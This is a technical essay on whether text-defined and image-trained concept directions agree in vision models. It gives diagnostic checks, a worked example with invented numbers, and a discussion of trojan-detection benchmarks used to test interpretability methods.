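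A subtler problem is that a clear word can cover things that look different. Nearly all waffled surfaces look alike, while stripes can be broad or narrow, on cloth or on a zebra. Results from Campi and colleagues fit this explanation. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the cosine from 0.48 to 0.92 for "striped" and from 0.32 to 0.93 for "pen". Setting aside copied details, the generator could evidently draw the right stripes once it had examples of them. For "cast iron" the cosine rose only from 0.52 to 0.54, so the mismatch there must have another cause.

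Agreement might depend on how often captions mention a property, but word counts alone would predict it poorly. "Waffled" must be far rarer in captions than "striped", "grass" or "plastic", yet its text-defined and image-trained vectors agree more closely than theirs do. "Left" and "right" are common words, but the directions for them have a cosine of about zero in UniAR. Word frequency could still affect prompt-embedding directions, since the waffled result comes from generated images. Counting the 41 concept names in a large set of captions and comparing the counts with prompt-embedding cosines would test this properly.

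The swatches suggest that showing the property in isolation helps with colour, but isolation isn't enough by itself. Photographs of frilly and waffled surfaces come from the same dataset of textures, yet their average cosines are 0.47 and 0.84 respectively. The edited picture pairs for size isolate the property better than any ordinary photograph could, and the cosine is still about zero.

The most useful thing to know about a property is whether the models represent it at all. Their failure to do so explains the disagreement on digits and on the head poses that CLIP misses. It probably also explains the disagreement on left and right, where even the directions built from text had little effect on UniAR's own text. Agreement requires that the models represent the property, but that isn't enough. CLIP's image features represent the decade of a photograph well enough for a correlation of 0.79,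 yet the best wording reached only 0.45.

A concept's type therefore looks like a weak predictor of agreement, useful mainly as a warning about position, pose and written characters. For other concepts, the concept's own photographs and models are a better guide than its category. An analyst can train one linear classifier on CLIP's image features for labelled photographs and another on the target layer's activations. If either fails, the text-defined and image-trained vectors are unlikely to agree in that layer. If both succeed, the remaining risk is that the text describes a different version of the concept from the one in the photographs. The analyst can look for this with little effort by generating a few dozen images.

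## Finding the cause of a disagreement and choosing a direction

When a text-defined and an image-trained direction disagree by more than noise allows, the cause may be the words, the photographs, the aligner, the vision-language model or the target model. Five checks can usually identify which. It makes sense to start with the easiest check and fix any problem it finds before moving on to the next.

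### Five checks and a worked case

| Check | Result to look for | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the prompt | The cosine with the image-trained direction is much higher for some phrasings than for others | The word is ambiguous |
| Swap the image set | Image-trained directions from two sources agree much less than two from the same source | At least one set of photographs is confounded |
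| Compare both directions in CLIP's own space | They agree there but not in the target layer | Aligner error, unless the target model lacks the concept |
| Test CLIP on labelled images | The text score separates the images poorly | The vision-language model lacks the concept or links the word to the wrong images |
| Train a classifier on ample images in the target layer | It fails, and more images don't help | The target model lacks the concept |

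A hypothetical analyst has built both directions for "striped" in the last feature layer of a ResNet-50 (all numbers here are invented). The image-trained direction comes from a classifier trained on 100 search-engine photographs, and the text-defined one comes from Text-to-Concept. Their cosine is 0.30, compared with 0.08 for unrelated concepts. Self-agreement is 0.81 for the photographs and 0.90 for five phrasings of the prompt, so the noise ceiling on the cosine is $\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.90} = 0.85$. The observed cosine is well below that, so this noise alone does not explain the disagreement.

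The analyst first checks the wording. The five phrasings, from "a striped object" to "a surface covered in parallel bands of colour", all have cosines between 0.27 and 0.33 with the image-trained direction, so ambiguity isn't the problem. With an ambiguous word like "crane", the phrase "a crane wading in a marsh" might reach 0.60 and "a crane on a building site" only 0.05, and the analyst would keep the phrase that matches the photographs. Switching to a bigger vision-language model may not help, since *From What to How* (2025) reports practical limitations in how even larger CLIP models encode text.

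Next, the analyst collects 100 striped photographs from ImageNet, showing flags, fish, awnings and animals, and trains a new direction on them. Its cosine with the old direction is only 0.50, whereas two directions trained on separate samples of the new photographs would have a cosine of 0.81. The photographs without stripes that score highest along the old direction show people in plain shirts, because the search engine had returned mostly fashion pictures. The new direction has a cosine of 0.48 with the text-defined direction, up from 0.30 for the old one.

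A shift this large is realistic. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) trained concept directions on the synthetic Elements images, where they knew the true directions. Training on images like those in the final task gave an average cosine of 0.96 with the true directions, while training on abstract patterns that showed the same concepts gave 0.47. The classifiers trained on abstract patterns were still 98% accurate on such patterns but 77% accurate on the task images, so a test on held-out images from the same source as the training set would not have revealed the problem.

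Schmalwasser and colleagues also describe a warning sign that requires no concept labels. They train a classifier to tell the two image sets apart by their features and convert its error rate $\epsilon$ into a distance:

$$\hat d \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never errs. Across pairs of four image sets, the distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the concept classifiers' actual error. In the invented case, the analyst compares each set of photographs, including its negatives, with ordinary ImageNet pictures. The classifier's error is 5% for the search-engine set and 40% for the new one, which gives distances of 1.8 and 0.4.

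The concept can also appear in the same place across the photographs, which can affect the CAV in layers that keep positions separate. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues restricted concepts to one part of the picture, and the resulting CAVs gave most weight to that part. Randomly flipping the photographs is a quick partial remedy, and it made their classifiers for "dark borders" in skin images more accurate.

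The third check is done within CLIP, without the aligner. The analyst trains a classifier direction on CLIP's image features for the new photographs and compares it with the text embedding minus the neutral prompt's embedding. The cosine is 0.75, much higher than the 0.48 in the ResNet-50. Since the words and the photographs agree fairly well in CLIP, the disagreement must arise in the transfer or in the target model.

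To find out which, the analyst checks how well the aligner predicts CLIP's "striped" score on photographs it was not fitted on. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* evaluates its aligners by $R^2$, the share of the variation they explain, which also works for a single concept's score. In the invented case, $R^2$ is 0.85 on the 3,000 photographs used for fitting but 0.30 on others, so the aligner has overfitted. Refitting it on 100,000 photographs raises $R^2$ on photographs not used for fitting to 0.60 and the cosine between the two directions to 0.66. Paraphrasing could not have revealed this error because all five phrases went through the same aligner. If $R^2$ had stayed low with more photographs, the ResNet-50's features would probably lack whatever CLIP's score measures.

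For the fourth check, the analyst scores 500 labelled photographs with CLIP. The text score has an AUROC of 0.87, while a classifier trained on CLIP's image features reaches 0.97. CLIP's image encoder therefore represents stripes well, but the phrase doesn't quite capture them. Most of the false alarms are railings, window blinds and bookshelves.

A concept such as "on the left" might well have failed this check completely. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) tested how well CLIP's attention locates the right object in simple rendered scenes when given one of the object's attributes. Colour worked best, followed by shape and material, and size and position worked worst.

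The kind of mistake matters as much as the number. Let $\ell(x)$ be the correct label of image $x$ (1 for striped, 0 otherwise), and let $e(x)$ be the amount by which CLIP's score, suitably rescaled, differs from it. If $v$ and $w$ are the least-squares directions for the label and for the score, both fitted on the same images, then

$$w - v = S_z^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, e)$$

where $S_z$ is the covariance matrix of the target features $f$. Random mistakes have no covariance with the features, so with enough images they cancel out. Railings have features of their own, and a score that is always too high for them adds a "railing" component to $w$.

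Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a more general version of this condition. Concept classifiers trained with 25% of the correct labels flipped at random were still 98% accurate, while those trained on labels from CLIP were only 56% accurate. They suggest measuring the correlation between the labelling errors and each feature, but the size of the errors also matters. Grounding DINO's errors had a slightly lower average correlation than CLIP's, yet its labels led to the worst class predictions in their tests.

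Finally, the analyst trains a classifier on the ResNet-50 layer's activations for 1,000 striped and 1,000 plain photographs. It reaches an AUROC of 0.96, so the target model does represent stripes, though this does not show that the model uses them to recognise zebras. With a small set, the classifier could have failed for lack of examples even if the model represented stripes. If the AUROC had levelled off near 0.60 as the analyst added photographs, choosing between the two directions in that layer would have been pointless.

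Replacing the photographs and then refitting the aligner has raised the cosine from 0.30 to 0.66. The railings are the most likely cause of the remaining disagreement. The analyst can test this by adding railings and blinds to the negatives for both directions. For $w$, this means subtracting the text embedding of "railings" as well as that of the neutral prompt. If the cosine rises again, the text-defined direction was partly a direction for parallel lines.

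### Which direction should be the reference

Using the word "error" in these checks assumes that one direction is right. Kim, Oh and colleagues argue for defining the direction with text. They object to the instability and the mixing of concepts such as "green" and "grass", and they consider it subjective to decide which photographs are good examples of an abstract word. They expect CLIP to reduce the mixing because it learned from a very large collection of images and captions.

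They tested this on two datasets, one of animals and one of birds, that list the attributes of each class. To explain what would turn a zebra into a polar bear, a method should give high scores to attributes that only polar bears have and low scores to those that only zebras have. The table gives the AUROC for their text-based method and for an earlier one that uses image-trained CAVs.

| Classifier | Animals, text | Animals, images | Birds, text | Birds, images |
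|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The text-based scores were higher than the image-based scores in all six comparisons. The first row needs no map between models, so the drop in text-based scores from that row to the others roughly shows how much the transfer lowers them. Most of that drop may have another cause, since the image-based scores fall too, and the text-based scores fall by only 0.01 to 0.05 more.

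However, the answer key lists how the animals differ rather than what the classifier uses to tell them apart. If a classifier recognised polar bears only by the snow, a faithful explanation would score badly. CLIP has probably learned from captions that zebras are striped, which helps it match such a list whatever the classifier does. The photographs also came from an image search, so better ones might have narrowed the gap.

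One of their examples comes closer to testing the classifier itself. The classifier had labeled a hippopotamus as a rhinoceros, and according to the text-based explanation, more "water" and less "field" would correct the prediction. When they replaced the background with water and left the animal unchanged, the prediction changed to hippopotamus. This is a single picture, but the same kind of edit could test any direction, whether it came from words or photographs.

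The argument for using images is that photographs show the property itself. An analyst who suspects that the "striped" direction also encodes "shirt" can look through the photographs and remove those of shirts. The hundreds of millions of captions behind a text embedding are too many to look through. A text-defined direction also brings in errors from the model that produced the embedding, and these may have nothing to do with the model under study.

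The experiment by Schmalwasser and colleagues supports both sides. They measured concept accuracy and how often a fixed, correct rule for combining the concept scores gave the right class. Guessing would give the right class about 3% of the time.

| Source of the concept directions | Concept accuracy on task images | Class accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% |
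| Images of another kind, true labels | 77% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 4% |

Well-matched images with true labels are clearly best. Whether poorly matched images or CLIP's labels are better depends on the measure. Grounding DINO seems to score well on concept accuracy partly because it often fails to detect the concepts, and "absent" is usually the correct answer. The test is also hard for vision-language models because it uses geometric shapes on white backgrounds, which are very different from the photographs they were trained on.

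Cosine similarity with the true direction can't distinguish accurate directions from less accurate ones here, because it was between 0.02 and 0.05 for all the directions trained on imperfect labels, including the ones that were 98% accurate. Apparently many different vectors separate these simple shapes equally well.

Even a direction trained on a good set of photographs can include information about other concepts. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues often found negative cosines between the directions for mutually exclusive concepts, so the direction for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". A text-defined direction may leave out those negations. Neither direction is wrong, because whether to include them depends on how we choose to define "red".

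The image-trained direction is the better reference for claims about what a particular model responds to, provided that its photographs resemble the model's usual images and a second set of photographs gives nearly the same direction. Otherwise, neither direction is the better reference by default, and a text-defined direction that passes the test on labelled images may be more reliable.

### Tests with a planted answer

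Researchers can avoid the question of reference by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether a method finds it. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test for an ImageNet classifier with 16 trojans, hidden rules that make the model give a wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. Four of the triggers were secret: a spoon could turn the prediction into "lawn mower", a carrot into "drum", a chair into "coho salmon" and a potted plant into "punching bag". These four worked only 18–40% of the time.

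Nicolson and colleagues report that TextCAVs came third in the competition and identified all four secret triggers. Only one of the other four entries also identified all four, using a network that generates image patches to fool the classifier. For the automated version of TextCAVs, Nicolson asked a language model for words related to each ImageNet class. He then ranked the words by how much more sensitive the trojaned model was to each one than a clean model was.

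The competition also included triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as jaguar fur and wood grain. Casper and colleagues conclude that style triggers remain hard to identify with current methods. The secret triggers were all objects, so the success with them is little evidence of how well TextCAVs would do with a pattern like "striped".

In the chest X-ray experiment, Nicolson and colleagues put the flaw in the training data instead, so that a collapsed lung always appeared with a support device. The biased model's AUROC for collapsed lung was 0.68 on ordinary test images, but 0.81 on test images with the same bias. Of its top 50 sentences for collapsed lung, 44 were about support devices, compared with 13 for the standard model. Nicolson and colleagues also labelled whether each of a class's top 50 sentences related to the disease. For collapsed lung, the share that did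 fell from 56% in the standard model to 4% in the biased one. For the other classes, it changed by at most 10 percentage points, so the method linked the flaw to the right disease.

Both tests show that TextCAVs can find real flaws, but neither measures agreement, because neither included image-trained CAVs for the same concepts. A text-defined direction can also succeed in a search like this when it agrees poorly with the image-trained one. Suppose the image-trained direction for "spoon" has a cosine of 0.5 with the class gradient and only 0.3 with the text-defined direction. The part the two directions share then gives the text-defined direction a cosine of about $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ with the gradient. If 5,000 other directions were random in a layer of 2,048 features, their highest cosine with the gradient would be about 0.08, so "spoon" would still rank first. Real concept directions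 aren't random, but the search succeeds as long as the right word scores higher than the others.

Comparing with a clean model makes the search even less sensitive to errors in the directions. If the text-defined direction for "spoon" also contains "kitchen", and both models respond to kitchens equally, subtracting one response from the other removes that error. In the X-ray test, many sentences describe the same tubes and pacemakers, so some of the sentences can have poor directions without changing the conclusion.

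The missing comparison would be fairly easy to add, because the X-ray data already have labels for support devices, and photographs of spoons and chairs are easy to find. Researchers could also use image-trained directions for these concepts to investigate an open problem. Nicolson and colleagues found that even in the standard model, some of the top sentences had no obvious connection to the disease. They could not tell whether this happened because the model used unexpected features, the map from CLIP was imperfect or the gradients were noisy. If an image-trained direction for the same concept also had a high sensitivity, the map would be unlikely to be the cause.

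### Choosing a direction

Text alone is enough when the aim is to find leads and a false lead does little harm, such as when an analyst wants to rank thousands of concepts for one class or try out a new idea within seconds. The vision-language model should first pass the test on labelled images for a sample of the concepts. Without an image-trained direction for comparison, reporting the ranking is also safer than reporting the sign of a single sensitivity, because a small error in the map can reverse that sign.

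Images alone are better when the vision-language model fails that test, as it may for position, pose, written characters or a subtle clinical sign. They also suit a claim that depends on one concept, such as that a skin-cancer model responds to rulers in the picture. For such a claim, it makes sense to use 100 to 200 varied photographs like those the model normally receives, and to check that a second set gives the same result.

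A hybrid is useful when there are only about ten labelled photographs and the aim is to recognise the concept as accurately as possible, because the text supplies information that the photographs can't. Some of the labelled photographs must stay out of training to test the result. Neither a hybrid nor the average of two finished vectors is evidence that words and images agree. If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.30, their average has a cosine of about 0.81 with each of them, which looks like agreement even though the two vectors still differ as much as before.

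For most audits, the best plan is to screen with text and confirm with images. The analyst ranks all the concepts by their text-defined directions, then collects photographs for the top 20. At 100 photographs per concept, the total is 2,000, however many concepts were on the list. Generated images can narrow the list further, but the final check should use real photographs, given the partial agreement that Astolfi and colleagues found.

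Confirming only the top 20 concepts can reveal false leads but not concepts that the text-defined directions ranked too low. The analyst should therefore also build image-trained directions for a few low-ranked concepts, including any that an expert would expect to matter. When both directions point to the same concept, the analyst can get evidence that depends on neither vector by editing that concept out of some class images and checking whether the prediction changes. If the directions still disagree after all five checks, the analyst should report both results and use the edited images to choose between them.
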